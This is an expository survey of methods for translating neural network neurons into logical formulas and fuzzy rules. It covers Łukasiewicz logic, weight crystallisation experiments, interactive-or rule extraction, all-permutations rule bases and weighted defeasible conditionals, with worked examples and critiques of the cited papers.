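Rounding the weights only after training can badly distort what a neuron computes. Leandro's final step clips each weight to the range from −1 to 1 and then rounds it, but only rounds the bias. P then becomes σ(A + B + C − D − 1), the 3-of-4 rule that differs from P on three of the sixteen true/false inputs. Q's bias of −1.6 becomes −2, which turns the neuron into A ⊙ B ⊙ C ⊙ ¬D, true on one input instead of eight. If the rounding happens during training, other neurons can make up for a lost weight. Four neurons with weights of 1 and −1 are enough to compute P exactly: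 U, V, U ⊕ A, and the conjunction of V and U ⊕ A.

### Splitting a neuron that fits neither case

To read an un-representable neuron, Leandro splits it into two smaller neurons, one feeding the other. Their biases must add up to the original bias, and neither may have a constant output. Repeated splitting leaves only neurons with two inputs, which are all readable. For σ(−x + y + z), it gives three formulas that are not equivalent:

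- z ⊕ (¬x ⊙ y) is wrongly true when x and z are true and y is false.
- ¬x ⊙ (y ⊕ z) is wrongly false when all three inputs are true.
- z ⊙ (¬x ⊕ y) is wrongly false when only y is true.

The method keeps the formula with the highest λ-similarity, where λ = e^(−mean absolute error). Each of these formulas is off by 1 on one of eight inputs, so the mean error is 1/8 and λ is e^(−0.125), or about 0.88. A perfect match scores 1, and a formula that is wrong on every true/false input scores e^(−1), or about 0.37, because no error can exceed 1.

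*Reverse Engineering and Symbolic Knowledge Extraction on Łukasiewicz Fuzzy Logics* (Leandro, 2018) uses λ for the error itself and reports that it stays between 0.125 and about 0.13 for this neuron in comparisons with up to 50 degrees of truth. The paper also concludes that such networks can express more than Łukasiewicz logic can, but McNaughton's theorem rules this out. The formula for T₂ in the previous section matches this neuron exactly. Splitting uses each input only once, so it can't find this formula.

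Exact formulas for neurons with many inputs can be very long even if every weight is 1. For a neuron that fires when at least 10 of 20 inputs are true, Zhang and Bölcskei's algorithm needs 352,715 variable occurrences, according to its length formula. Crystallisation therefore produces short formulas only if most weights become 0 or the biases fall at the ends of their range.

### Recovering known formulas

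Leandro first tested the method on truth tables generated from formulas. For one formula with six variables and four degrees of truth, the table had 4,096 rows, and the formula extracted from the trained network was equivalent to the original.

He then applied the method to 8,124 mushroom descriptions, each labelled edible or poisonous and coded as 111 true/false attributes. After a first round of training to select the relevant attributes, the method found a disjunction of two conjunctions, with three literals each, that was 98.9% accurate. A longer formula reached 99.2%. Another network was 100% accurate but contained three un-representable neurons, and the formula that approximated it misclassified 40 cases. According to Leandro, un-representable neurons become more frequent as the required accuracy rises. He reports no separate test set and chose the models after several attempts, so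 these figures are probably optimistic.

### Three ways to reach whole numbers

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, Leandro's 2026 paper, compares three training strategies.

The Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm estimates the best change to all weights at once by solving a system of linear equations. A damping term keeps the change from becoming too large. Leandro's original version scaled the damping by quantities that are close to zero when the weights are close to zero, so the damping had almost no effect at the start of training. Weights with a combined size of about 0.1 could then change by about 47. The corrected version uses the same damping for every weight. Whether the weights end up near whole numbers still depends on the starting point, and solving the equations takes too much computation beyond a few thousand weights.

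In straight-through estimation, the program stores ordinary weights but computes the network's output with rounded ones. A stored weight above 1/3 acts as 1, one below −1/3 acts as −1, and anything in between acts as 0. If a stored weight moves from 0.30 to 0.35, for example, the network starts to use that input. Training needs a slope to follow, and the slope of the rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so the program adjusts the stored weights as if they had not been rounded.

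**Proximal regularisation.** For the first 65% of training, the program minimises only the prediction error. It then adds two penalties:

λₛ Σ|w| + λₐ Σ w²(1 − w²)

Here λₛ and λₐ set the strength of the penalties and are unrelated to λ-similarity. The first penalty pushes all weights towards 0. The second is zero at −1, 0 and 1 and highest at about ±0.71, so it pushes a weight of 0.6 towards 0 and one of 0.8 towards 1. Beyond 1 the second penalty becomes negative and keeps pushing weights outwards, so the method depends on cutting them back to the allowed range at the end.

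All three strategies also use a smooth form of rounding late in training. For weights between 0 and 1, it replaces w with cosⁿ((1 − w) × 90°), where n rises from 2 to 4, 8 and 16. With n = 2, 0.8 becomes 0.90 and 0.3 becomes 0.21. The paper describes the limit for large n as ordinary rounding, but in that limit the formula sends every weight below 1 to 0. Applying the formula once with each of the four values of n in turn changes 0.75 to 0.83 but 0.7 to 0.14, so some weights well above 0.5 can end up near 0.

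### Results on six data sets

The experiments used six data sets from the public UCI Machine Learning Repository, with ten trials of each strategy on each data set. The Levenberg–Marquardt networks also had residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. The table gives the mean accuracy on test cases and, in brackets, the number of trials in which the weights crystallised.

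| Data set | Levenberg–Marquardt | Straight-through | Proximal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 66.8% (6) | 66.5% (10) | 66.0% (10) |
| Heart Disease | 57.0% (9) | 60.7% (10) | 60.0% (10) |
| MONK-1 | 56.5% (7) | 60.0% (10) | 55.8% (10) |
| MONK-2 | 63.1% (7) | 70.4% (10) | 67.1% (10) |
| MONK-3 | 71.4% (10) | 63.2% (10) | 47.2% (10) |
| Breast Cancer | 63.2% (0) | 57.2% (10) | 63.2% (10) |

Straight-through estimation and proximal regularisation always crystallise because they end by rounding the weights, so their perfect crystallisation rates don't show that the networks learned anything. On five of the six data sets, all ten trials of proximal regularisation had exactly the same accuracy. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* attributes this to the first penalty removing useful weights too early, which leaves networks that give the same answer for every input.

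The other strategies often did little better than always giving the same answer. Of the 61 Heart Disease test patients, 37 were healthy, so always answering "healthy" would be right 60.7% of the time, the same as the mean for straight-through estimation. On MONK-2, always answering "false" is right on 67.1% of the test cases. The Mushroom results are far below the earlier formula's 98.9%, but that formula came from a network trained on preselected attributes, while the new figures average ten trials and use separate test cases. The comparison includes no ordinary network, so it doesn't show how much restricting the weights reduced accuracy.

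### The MONK-3 formula

The best-known result of the paper is a formula that Levenberg–Marquardt training found for MONK-3, an artificial problem about robots:

¬(body shape ⊕ jacket colour)

Each name stands for one particular value of that attribute. The formula was right on 97.2% of the test cases, but it comes from a single trial. The average accuracy over ten trials was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.2 percentage points.

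The rule behind MONK-3 is known. A copy of the data set's documentation on Hugging Face gives it as

(a5 = 3 ∧ a4 = 1) ∨ (a5 ≠ 4 ∧ a2 ≠ 3)

where a2 is the body shape and a5 the jacket colour. The extracted formula is the second half of this rule. The first half matters only when a2 = 3, a4 = 1 and a5 = 3, which is the case for 12 of the 432 possible robots, or 2.8%. These 12 cases account for all of the formula's errors.

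*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* instead attributes the errors to wrong labels in the data, but according to the documentation, the 5% of wrong labels are only in the training set. They may still have contributed indirectly. The 122 training examples include about six wrong labels, and only three or four examples would be expected to depend on the missing half, so training could easily treat that half as noise.

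### A formula for heart disease

One proximal trial produced a formula with five of the 22 Heart Disease features. Two hidden neurons survived:

- n₁ = ¬(blood pressure) ⊙ ¬(ST depression) ⊙ ¬(blocked vessels)
- n₂ = (maximum heart rate) ⊙ ¬(blocked vessels) ⊙ ¬(chest pain of type 4)

ST depression is a change in the heart's electrical signal during exercise, and type 4 means the patient has no symptoms. The network's output for "disease" is ¬n₁ ⊙ ¬n₂. For a patient with a blood pressure of 0.27, a heart rate of 0.79 and zero for every other input, n₁ is 0.73 and n₂ is 0.79, so the output is max(0, 0.27 + 0.21 − 1) = 0. Any patient with the maximum value for blocked vessels gets an output of 1, whatever the other values are.

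The formula uses graded feature values without cutoffs, but every feature has a weight of 1 or −1. The relative strengths of the features therefore depend on how the measurements were scaled to the range from 0 to 1. The paper reports an accuracy of 85.0% for the formula. This result can't be from any of the ten proximal trials in the table, which all scored 60.0%.

### Are residual connections exact by construction?

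The paper's main theorem concerns merge neurons, which add the output F of an inner layer to the value h that bypasses that layer. A merge neuron computes σ(F + h + b), with both weights fixed at 1. It equals F ⊙ h when the bias b is −1 and F ⊕ h when b is 0. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* concludes that merge neurons are exact "by construction", with no constraint on the inner layer's weights.

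This holds only if F lies between 0 and 1. The definition of a residual block assumes that it does, but it also describes the inner layer as linear with real-valued weights, so the layer's output can fall outside that range. Suppose F is 1.6, h is 0.3 and b is −1. The merge neuron outputs 0.9, but a Łukasiewicz conjunction can't exceed either of its parts, so the output should be at most 0.3. Applying the truncated identity to F first would reduce it to 1, and the merge neuron would correctly output 0.3.

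The theorem covers only the last step of the block. It doesn't guarantee that b becomes a whole number or that F has a readable formula. If the inner layer has fractional weights or unrepresentable neurons, "F and h" is still exact, but F itself is unreadable.

In the MONK-3 network, both paths carried the same value y, the disjunction of body shape and jacket colour. The merge neuron computed y ⊙ y, which equals y on true/false inputs, so it added nothing to the formula. On graded inputs, y ⊙ y and y differ. If y is 0.5, the network outputs ¬(0.5 ⊙ 0.5) = 1, while the published formula gives 0.5.

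Residual connections seem to help with training. On Heart Disease, networks trained with Levenberg–Marquardt crystallised in nine of ten trials with residual connections and in none without them. The paper's explanation is that fewer weights have to reach whole numbers independently. But the residual connection in the MONK-3 network had trained weights of its own, so these connections can also add weights that need to crystallise.

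### Restricting weights before or extracting formulas after

Zhang and Bölcskei's algorithm takes a trained network and preserves its function, but the formula can be too long to write down. Crystallisation can give a formula of a few literals, but the network may learn poorly or not at all. It also can't explain a network that someone else has already trained, because it has to train a new one. When every neuron is readable, the formula has perfect fidelity to the crystallised network, so any loss is in accuracy rather than fidelity.

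The two approaches could be combined. Zhang and Bölcskei's algorithm accepts whole-number weights of any size, so training could allow a weight of 2, as in P, and the algorithm could replace the approximate splitting. The total weight per neuron would have to stay small to keep the formulas short. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* does not test this combination.

### Training as a series of logical deductions

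Leuştean and Macovei (2025), in *Łukasiewicz Logic with Actions for Neural Networks training*, use logic to describe the training process. They start from Łukasiewicz logic with rational coefficients and add actions for starting, running and stopping the training. A formula can state that an action takes place when the network has particular weights, and the axioms determine the next step. In one example, a small network outputs about 0.6 when the target is 0.8 and the permitted error is 0.1, so under the axioms the weights are updated and another round begins. They implemented the system in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check proofs.

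The weights in this system remain rational numbers between 0 and 1 instead of becoming whole numbers, and they appear as numbers in the extracted formula. The system does not allow negative weights, so no input can count against the output as D does in P.

Leuştean and Macovei tested the approach on two interlocking crescents of points, a standard classification exercise, with 6,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Their network classified 89% of the test examples correctly, compared with 96% for a conventional network of the same size. The conventional network also used different activation functions and a different measure of error, so the restriction on the weights may explain only part of the gap.

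## Fuzzy if-then rules with graded categories

No formula of Łukasiewicz logic computes a logistic neuron exactly, because these formulas compute only functions made of straight segments. Fuzzy if-then rules can, because the degree of membership in their categories can follow a curve. A rule such as "if x is large, then y is high" contains no number, but a computer can't apply it until someone defines the degree to which each value of x counts as large. The strength of a connection can be stored in that definition or in the rule's conclusion.

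### From categories to one output

A membership function gives the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a value belongs to a category. Suppose the level x of a tank runs from 0 (empty) to 1 (full). "The level is high" could have the membership function x, and "the level is low" could have 1 − x. A level of 0.6 is then high to degree 0.6 and low to degree 0.4. Many other shapes are possible, and the software that Holeňa (2005) describes in *Extraction of Fuzzy Logic Rules from Data* offers seven, including triangles, bell curves and S-shaped curves such as the logistic function. Each has two or three adjustable numbers that set properties such as its position and its width or steepness.

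Two rules could control the valve that fills the tank:

- IF the level is low THEN open the valve to 80%
- IF the level is high THEN open the valve to 10%

A program first finds the membership of the level in each category. If a condition joins several categories with "and", the program combines their degrees into one, usually by taking the smallest or by multiplying them. The result is the rule's firing degree, m. In a Takagi–Sugeno system, each rule has a number or a linear function f as its conclusion, and the output is the weighted average

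Σ mᵢfᵢ / Σ mᵢ

At a level of 0.6, this is (0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 10)/(0.4 + 0.6) = 38, so the valve opens to 38%. An additive system skips the division by the sum of the firing degrees. In a Mamdani system, each rule's conclusion is a fuzzy category, such as "the valve is wide open". The program scales or clips each category by its rule's firing degree, merges the results and typically takes the centre of gravity of the merged shape as the output.

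Changing 80 to 90 in the first rule would raise the output to 42%. Changing the shape of "low" so that it reaches zero at a level of 0.5 would lower the output to 10% without changing the wording of either rule.

### Logistic neurons and the interactive-or

Benítez, Castro and Requena (1997), in *Are artificial neural networks black boxes?*, proved that an ordinary network with one layer of logistic hidden neurons and linear outputs is equivalent to an additive fuzzy system. For a network with one output, each hidden neuron becomes one rule. The neuron's activation is the degree to which the rule fires, and its weight to the output is the rule's conclusion.

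The condition of such a rule would still be a weighted sum of all the inputs. To give each input its own category, Benítez and colleagues needed a way to combine the separate memberships into the neuron's activation. They defined the interactive-or:

a ∗ b = ab / ((1 − a)(1 − b) + ab)

It has the property that logistic(x + y) = logistic(x) ∗ logistic(y). To prove this, let a be logistic(x) and b be logistic(y). Then a/(1 − a) = eˣ and b/(1 − b) = eʸ. The definition of the interactive-or gives

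(a ∗ b) / (1 − a ∗ b) = a/(1 − a) × b/(1 − b) = eˣ × eʸ = e^(x + y)

Only one number between 0 and 1 has this ratio to its complement, and that number is logistic(x + y).

Despite its name, the operator differs from both the usual "or" and the usual "and". Two degrees above 0.5 reinforce each other, so 0.9 ∗ 0.9 is 0.988. Two degrees below 0.5 pull each other down, so 0.3 ∗ 0.3 is 0.155. Degrees equally far above and below 0.5 cancel, as in 0.9 ∗ 0.1 = 0.5, and combining a degree with 0.5 leaves that degree unchanged.

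The truncated identity has no such operator, because it destroys information about the sum. The sums −0.3 and −0.5 both give an output of 0, but adding 0.8 to them gives 0.5 and 0.3. Neurons P and Q therefore need a logistic activation here. For P,

logistic(2A + B + C − D − 1) = logistic(2A) ∗ logistic(B) ∗ logistic(C) ∗ logistic(−D) ∗ logistic(−1)

The first four terms are membership functions, and the last is a constant, 0.27. To put a membership function into words, Benítez and colleagues use the point at which it reaches 0.9. The logistic function reaches 0.9 at about 2.2 (more precisely, at the natural logarithm of 9). With a positive weight w, logistic(wx) therefore reaches 0.9 when x is 2.2/w, and the category becomes "x is greater than about 2.2/w". A negative weight gives the complement, "x is not greater than about 2.2/|w|". For P, the cut-offs are 2.2/2 = 1.1 for A and 2.2/1 =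 2.2 for the other inputs:

IF A is greater than about 1.1 ∗ B is greater than about 2.2 ∗ C is greater than about 2.2 ∗ D is not greater than about 2.2 ∗ 0.27 THEN add v to the output

Here v is the weight from P to the output neuron. At A = B = 0.6 and C = D = 0, the four memberships are 0.77, 0.65, 0.5 and 0.5. Combining them with 0.27 gives 0.69, which is logistic(0.8), the neuron's exact activation.

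The rule keeps every connection strength, since dividing 2.2 by a cut-off gives that connection's weight. It also distinguishes P from Q, whose cut-offs are about 0.96, 2.4, 1.8 and 2.0.

### When a category lies outside the input range

P's inputs run only from 0 to 1, so A can never exceed 1.1 and B can never exceed 2.2. Across that range, A's membership rises from 0.5 to 0.88, and B's rises from 0.5 to 0.73. Someone who read the rule literally would expect it never to apply, but P's activation is 0.73 when only A is true. The rule's wording is therefore misleading, even though its arithmetic is exact. For inputs between 0 and 1, this problem arises whenever a weight is smaller than 2.2.

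In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks by Means of Fuzzy Rules* (2002), Castro, Mantas and Benítez extended the method with a new operator in the rule's condition, so that the categories fit the range of the inputs. A simple operator that averages where the interactive-or adds shows why this can help. With four inputs, one can multiply all the weights by 4 before forming the categories, because the averaging cancels the factor. A's membership function becomes logistic(8A), and B's becomes logistic(4B). The cut-offs fall to about 0.28 and 0.55, both inside the range. At A = B = 0.6 and C = D = 0, the average inside the logistic function is (4.8 + 2.4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1.8. Adding the bias of −1 gives 0.8, as before.

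With this simple operator, however, categories such as "A is greater than about 0.28" depend partly on how many inputs the rule lists. If P had a fifth input with a weight of 0, the factor would be 5 and the cut-offs would move to 0.22 and 0.44, although the neuron would compute the same function.

*Extended neuro-fuzzy models of multilayer perceptrons* (2004) also uses the interactive-or to prove that a modified multilayer network is functionally equivalent to a kind of fuzzy inference system.

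### Radial basis networks

Some networks need no new operator. A neuron in a radial basis network responds to how close an input is to a stored centre, instead of to a weighted sum. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, centre c₁ to cₙ and width σ, its activation is usually

exp(−((x₁ − c₁)² + … + (xₙ − cₙ)²) / 2σ²)

The exponential function turns the sum into a product of bell curves, one for each input. Each curve is a membership function for "xᵢ is close to cᵢ", and multiplication serves as the "and". Suppose a neuron with two inputs, A and B, has its centre at A = 0.8 and B = 0.2 and a width of 0.2. At A = 0.6 and B = 0.4, each membership is 0.61. Their product, 0.37, is the neuron's activation. The rule is "IF A is close to 0.8 and B is close to 0.2 THEN v", where v is again the neuron's weight to the output.

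Jang and Sun published this equivalence in 1993. It holds under five conditions:

- The fuzzy system has one rule for each radial basis neuron.
- Every conclusion is a constant.
- The system multiplies memberships to compute a firing degree.
- The bell curves within a rule all have the same width.
- Both systems combine their results in the same way, either as a weighted sum or as a weighted average.

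The condition on widths is needed because the neuron has a single σ for all its inputs. A rule with a narrow width for A and a wide one for B would require a neuron that measures distance differently in the two directions.

The positions and widths of the categories, along with the conclusions, store what the network has learned. Such rules are easier to put into words than P's, because a centre is a set of input values that a reader can picture. But the equivalence doesn't help with P itself, because raising A always raises P's weighted sum, whereas a radial basis neuron responds less once A moves past the centre.

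### The all-permutations rule base

Kolman and Margaliot (2005), in *Are artificial neural networks white boxes?*, returned to standard feedforward networks. They introduced the all-permutations fuzzy rule base, a Mamdani-type system, and proved it equivalent to such a network. It has one rule for every combination of "large" and "small" across the hidden neurons, rather than one rule per hidden neuron.

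Suppose P and Q are hidden neurons with tanh activations, and the output is 3 times P's activation plus Q's. For a neuron with weighted sum s, the membership function is logistic(2s) for "positive" and logistic(−2s) for "negative". These two degrees add up to 1, and their difference is tanh(s). Each rule's conclusion adds a neuron's output weight if the rule's condition on that neuron's sum is "positive" and subtracts it if the condition is "negative". The firing degrees below are for A = B = 0.6 and C = D = 0, which give weighted sums of 0.8 and 0.32.

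| 2A + B + C − D − 1 | 2.3A + 0.9B + 1.2C − 1.1D − 1.6 | Conclusion | Firing degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0.545 |
| positive | negative | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0.287 |
| negative | positive | −3 + 1 = −2 | 0.110 |
| negative | negative | −3 − 1 = −4 | 0.058 |

The weighted average is 2.30, the same as 3 × tanh(0.8) + tanh(0.32). They match because the rules in which P's sum is positive have a total firing degree of 0.832, and the others have 0.168. The output weight of 3 therefore contributes 3 × (0.832 − 0.168), which is 3 × tanh(0.8). The same argument works for each neuron in a hidden layer of any size.

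The rules keep all the network's weights. The weights into the hidden neurons appear in the conditions, which are graded versions of those in oblique rules, and the weights into the output appear in the conclusions. But n hidden neurons give 2ⁿ rules, so ten neurons give 1,024 rules and thirty give more than a billion. Most of their content is repetition, since n output weights and a bias determine all the conclusions.

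An exact conversion is therefore only a starting point, and Kolman and Margaliot's book *Knowledge-Based Neurocomputing* has a chapter on simplifying the rules. The structure of the rule base allows several kinds of saving:

1. Drop small weights from the weighted sums, so that each condition mentions fewer inputs.
2. Remove a hidden neuron with a small output weight. If Q's output weight were 0.05 instead of 1, merging the rules that differ only in Q would halve their number and change the output by less than 0.05.
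3. Delete rules that hardly ever fire. If P's sum is well above zero on all the data, the rules that require a negative sum contribute almost nothing.
4. Use only the rule with the highest firing degree instead of averaging. In the table, this would change the output from 2.30 to 4, which might be acceptable for choosing a class but not for predicting a quantity.

After any of these steps, the rules are no longer exactly equivalent to the network, so the equivalence theorem does not guarantee the fidelity of the shortened version.

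### Holeňa's general algorithm

Holeňa looked for formulas of an established fuzzy logic, in which "and" and "or" obey fixed laws. He stated that all existing methods for extracting fuzzy rules relied on networks built specially for the purpose. His statement omits the method of Benítez and colleagues, which extracts rules from an ordinary network. But their rules use the interactive-or, which does not fit the logics he considered. In those logics, combining a degree with "completely true" by "and" leaves the degree unchanged, whereas the interactive-or leaves a degree unchanged only when combining it with 0.5.

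His own example of a specialised network learns conjunctions of categories joined by "or". It has one hidden neuron for each category, and training adjusts the positions and widths of the membership functions to minimise the squared error. The user chooses the shape of these functions and whether "and" is the Łukasiewicz connective or multiplication. Everything the network learns is in the membership functions, so no later extraction step is necessary. But nobody would train such a network for ordinary prediction, so the method can't explain a network already in use.

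Holeňa therefore also sketched an algorithm for general multilayer networks with continuous activation functions. In its basic form, it handles one hidden layer and inputs between 0 and 1:

1. Replace each activation function with a chain of m straight segments, choosing m large enough to keep the output within a required precision.
2. Divide the space of inputs into regions on which every hidden neuron stays on one segment. The network's approximated output is linear in each region.
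3. Cut these regions, and the space above and below the output's graph, into triangles or their higher-dimensional counterparts. Refine them until functions with whole-number coefficients fit together across them.
4. Build the Schauder hats, the small pyramid-shaped functions that Zhang and Bölcskei later used in their comparison.
5. Write each hat as a formula and combine the formulas. An extra variable, bound by "there is", allows the result to represent fractional coefficients.

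The amount of computation starts to grow in the second step. With 10 hidden neurons and 20 segments each, the bound on the number of regions is 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion. Most of the other steps are also exponential. The last is doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. For example, 2^(2ⁿ) rises from 256 to 65,536 when n rises from 3 to 4. The worst part is writing the formulas for the hats, because the procedure considers every possible order of a hat's linear pieces, and ten pieces have 3,628,800 possible orders.

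Holeňa concluded that extraction from general networks is possible in principle but that his algorithm is not practical. He suggested keeping only the regions that contain a training example, so that there could be no more regions than examples.

The doubly exponential running time comes from Mundici's constructive proof of McNaughton's theorem, which the last steps rely on. It doesn't prove that every method must be as slow. Zhang and Bölcskei avoid the hats by reading the formula from the network's layers, and Preto and Finger's construction keeps the result to polynomial size. After Holeňa's first step, the activation functions consist of straight segments, which a few ReLU neurons can reproduce, so the newer methods could in principle replace the remaining steps.

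### Are exact fuzzy rules readable?

In *Extracting symbolic knowledge from recurrent neural networks*, Kolman and Margaliot (2009) describe fuzzy rule systems as white boxes that process information in a form people can easily understand, verify and refine. If a network is equivalent to a fuzzy rule system, that could mean the network is a white box too, but it could equally mean that some fuzzy rule systems are black boxes, because equivalence works in both directions.

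A theorem by Bede, Kosheleva and Kreinovich (2025) makes the difficulty plain, although they did not intend it as an objection. In *For Which Activation Functions, Any Neural Network Is Equivalent to a Takagi-Sugeno*, they show that two rules are enough for any network whose activation functions are bounded. If the network's output f always lies between −B and B, the rules are:

- IF the input belongs to a category with membership (f + B)/2B THEN B
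- IF the input belongs to a category with membership (B − f)/2B THEN −B

The memberships add up to 1, and the weighted average is f. Neuron P uses the usual truncated identity, so its output stays between −1 and 1, and B can be 1. When P outputs 0.8, the memberships are 0.9 and 0.1, and the rules give 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The fidelity is perfect, and every weight is still there. But each category's membership is just the neuron's output rescaled, so applying the rules requires running the neuron. The rules' conclusions, 1 and −1, would be the same for Q or for a network with a million neurons.

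The output of a ReLU neuron has no upper bound, so rules with constant conclusions are not enough unless the inputs have a limited range. Bede and colleagues prove that linear conclusions are enough for all networks whose activation functions grow no faster than a linear function. Their construction uses 3m + 3 rules for m inputs, or 15 for a ReLU version of P. Its membership functions also come from the network's output.

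Less extreme systems can also be hard to read. Holeňa illustrated his specialised method on materials science data with ten conjunctions over 13 variables. That makes 130 categories, each with at least two adjustable numbers, so a reader has at least 260 numbers to interpret. P's interactive-or rule is short, but a reader has to learn an unfamiliar operator and accept cut-offs that no input can reach.

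Defenders of fuzzy rules can reply that equivalence was never meant to be the whole explanation. Bede and colleagues call the translation a possible first step and concede that a description in natural language need not be convincing. *Can neural networks be easily interpreted in software cost estimation?* (2002) maps a three-layer network for predicting the effort of software projects to fuzzy rules, and argues that the network is easy to interpret if the rules are. This claim rightly depends on the particular rules.

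One way to meet that burden is to choose categories that specialists already use. For recordings of the brain's electrical activity, Holeňa proposed categories based on the standard frequency bands (delta, theta, alpha and beta) instead of letting training choose a separate shape for every frequency. A neurologist could then at least recognise what each condition refers to. The restriction may reduce accuracy, because the best-fitting categories may not match the familiar ones.

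Kolman and Margaliot demonstrated their method on the benchmark problem of recognising digits on an LED display in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks Using the All-Permutations Fuzzy Rule Base* (2007). Setiono and Tanaka (2010) took up the same problem in *Neural Network Rule Extraction and the LED Display Recognition Problem*. They removed connections from their networks until only a few hidden neurons and connections remained, and the smaller networks still recognised all ten digits. The rules they extracted were crisp, meaning that their conditions are simply true or false. Graded categories add little on this problem because a segment of an LED display is either on or off. They are more useful for measurements such as temperature or pressure, where a crisp rule would switch abruptly from one conclusion to another at a cut-off.

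## Logics that keep each weight as a number

A reader can recover P's weights from its fuzzy rule by dividing 2.2 by each cut-off, but the rule doesn't state them. Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2020), in *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics*, instead write each weight beside a short sentence. They use a description logic, a logic for describing categories, called concepts, and their members, and add statements that allow exceptions, such as "typical horses are tall". A weighted conditional is such a statement with a positive or negative number attached.

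### From connections to conditionals

In the translation, every neuron becomes a concept. The neuron's activation on an input is the degree to which that input belongs to the concept. Every connection becomes one conditional, so P turns into this list:

| Conditional | Weight |
|---|---|
| Typical P are A | 2 |
| Typical P are B | 1 |
| Typical P are C | 1 |
| Typical P are D | −1 |
| Typical P are anything | −1 |

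The last line is the bias. Giordano and Theseider Dupré treat a bias as the weight of an extra input that is always 1. The concept "anything" represents that input because every case belongs to it completely.

The signal runs from A to P, but the conditionals run from P to A because they describe a typical P. In an example from *From Weighted Conditionals of Multilayer Perceptrons to Gradual Argumentation and Back*, being a bird counts 100 towards being a typical penguin, being black counts 50, and flying counts −70. Reddy, a red bird that flies, scores 100 − 70 = 30. Opus doesn't fly, and is a bird to degree 0.8 and black to degree 0.8, so he scores 80 + 40 = 120 and is the more typical penguin. The same calculation for neuron P gives its weighted sum.

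### Typical cases

Each concept ranks all cases from most to least typical. Its typical members are the cases that belong to it to the highest degree, provided this degree is above 0.

With true/false inputs, P fires on eight combinations and outputs 1 on each, so all eight are typical. In one of them, B and C are true but A is false, so "typical P are A" is false even though the list contains it with a weight of 2. This is consistent because a weighted conditional only contributes to the ranking of cases, and the cases need not satisfy it.

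Neuron Q outputs 1 on only four combinations: A with B, A with C, A with B and C, and all four inputs together. A is true in all four, so typical cases of Q are cases of A. Typicality thus distinguishes two neurons that share the same four Boolean rules, because it excludes Q's weaker cases, such as B and C without A, where Q outputs 0.5.

Giordano and Theseider Dupré also sketch a probabilistic version that takes weaker cases into account by averaging degrees over all inputs. If the sixteen combinations are equally likely, the probability of A given P is the sum of P's outputs when A is true divided by the sum of all its outputs, which is 7/8, or 0.875. For Q it is 6/6.5, or about 0.92. Because an average over one input is just that input's degree, the probability of a concept given a single input equals the neuron's activation on that input. This doesn't mean that a neuron with an activation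 of 0.8 is right 80% of the time.

### Tying degrees to weighted sums

The conditionals give each case a weighted sum, but they don't say what degree of membership follows from it. Giordano and Theseider Dupré have used three conditions to link the two:

- **Coherent:** one case belongs to the concept to a higher degree than another exactly when its weighted sum is higher.
- **Faithful:** if one case belongs to a higher degree than another, its weighted sum is higher. Cases with different sums may have the same degree.
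- **φ-coherent:** the degree is φ(weighted sum), where φ is the neuron's activation function.

For the first two conditions, cases with degree 0 get a sum of minus infinity, which puts them all in last place.

P is faithful but not coherent. Its sum is 2 when A and B are both true and 1 when only A is true, but it outputs 1 in both cases. With a logistic activation, P would be coherent, because a higher sum always gives a higher output. Giordano and Theseider Dupré proved that a network's activations are coherent if every activation function is strictly increasing and its values are above 0 and at most 1. Functions that never decrease but can stay level, such as the truncated identity, guarantee only faithfulness.

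Coherence with a set of conditionals doesn't determine P's activation function, the scale of its weights or its bias. Suppose P has a logistic activation. The inputs A = B = 0.6 and A = 0.5, B = 0.3, with C and D at 0, have sums of 0.8 and 0.3 and give outputs of 0.69 and 0.57. If the activation were logistic(3s), where s is the sum, the outputs would be 0.92 and 0.71. Both versions put the two inputs in the same order, so both are coherent with the same conditionals. Doubling all the weights wouldn't change the order either, nor would dropping the bias, which adds the same amount to every sum.

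In later layers, changing the activation function can even change the order of the inputs. For example, another neuron might compute an increasing function of 2P + E, where E is 0 for the first input and 0.3 for the second. With the logistic activation in P, 2P + E is 1.38 for the first input and 1.45 for the second, so the second ranks higher. With logistic(3s), the values are 1.83 and 1.72, so the first ranks higher.

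Giordano and Theseider Dupré acknowledge that coherence doesn't determine the activation functions. The conditionals describe every network with the same weights and any suitable activation function, so whatever follows from them under coherence is true of all these networks.

**Why φ-coherence is exact.** Under φ-coherence, every neuron has an equation that gives its degree in terms of the degrees of its inputs. In a feedforward network, one can solve these equations layer by layer, so the only solution for each network input is the set of activations the network computes. In a network with loops, the solutions are the stationary states, in which no neuron's activation would change further. This exactness depends on the bias and φ, which aren't in the conditionals and have to be supplied separately.

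**Reasoning with exceptions.** Statements about typical cases follow different laws from ordinary implications. Typical birds fly, but typical penguins don't, although penguins are birds. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor (KLM) proposed postulates that a logic of such statements should satisfy. One is that if typical P are A and typical P are B, then typical cases of "P and A" are also B. *On the KLM properties of a fuzzy DL with Typicality* (2021) concludes that most of these postulates hold in the fuzzy version, depending on their formulation and the choice of fuzzy connectives.

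### Checking statements about a trained network

The simplest way to check a statement is to run the network on a set of inputs, record the activation of every neuron, and see whether the statement holds in the record. *From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models through Multiple Preferences* (2021) describes this as model checking. Testing "typical P are A" means finding the inputs with the highest output and checking whether A is true in all of them. The method doesn't need the conditionals, but its result covers only the inputs in the set.

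Entailment covers every possible input. A statement is entailed if it holds in all models of the conditionals, but for fuzzy description logics in general, no program can decide this in every case. Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2022), in *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks*, therefore restrict the degrees to 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, and round each neuron's output to the nearest of these values. They use answer set programming (ASP), in which a programmer writes down rules and constraints and a solver finds the assignments that satisfy them. The check has four steps:

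1. The program gives every concept one of the permitted degrees. It rounds the weights to a fixed number of decimal places and stores them as whole numbers.
2. It rejects any assignment in which a neuron's degree differs from the rounded activation for its weighted sum.
3. Among the remaining assignments, it prefers those with the highest degree for the concept in question. These are the typical cases.
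4. The statement is entailed if it holds in all the preferred assignments.

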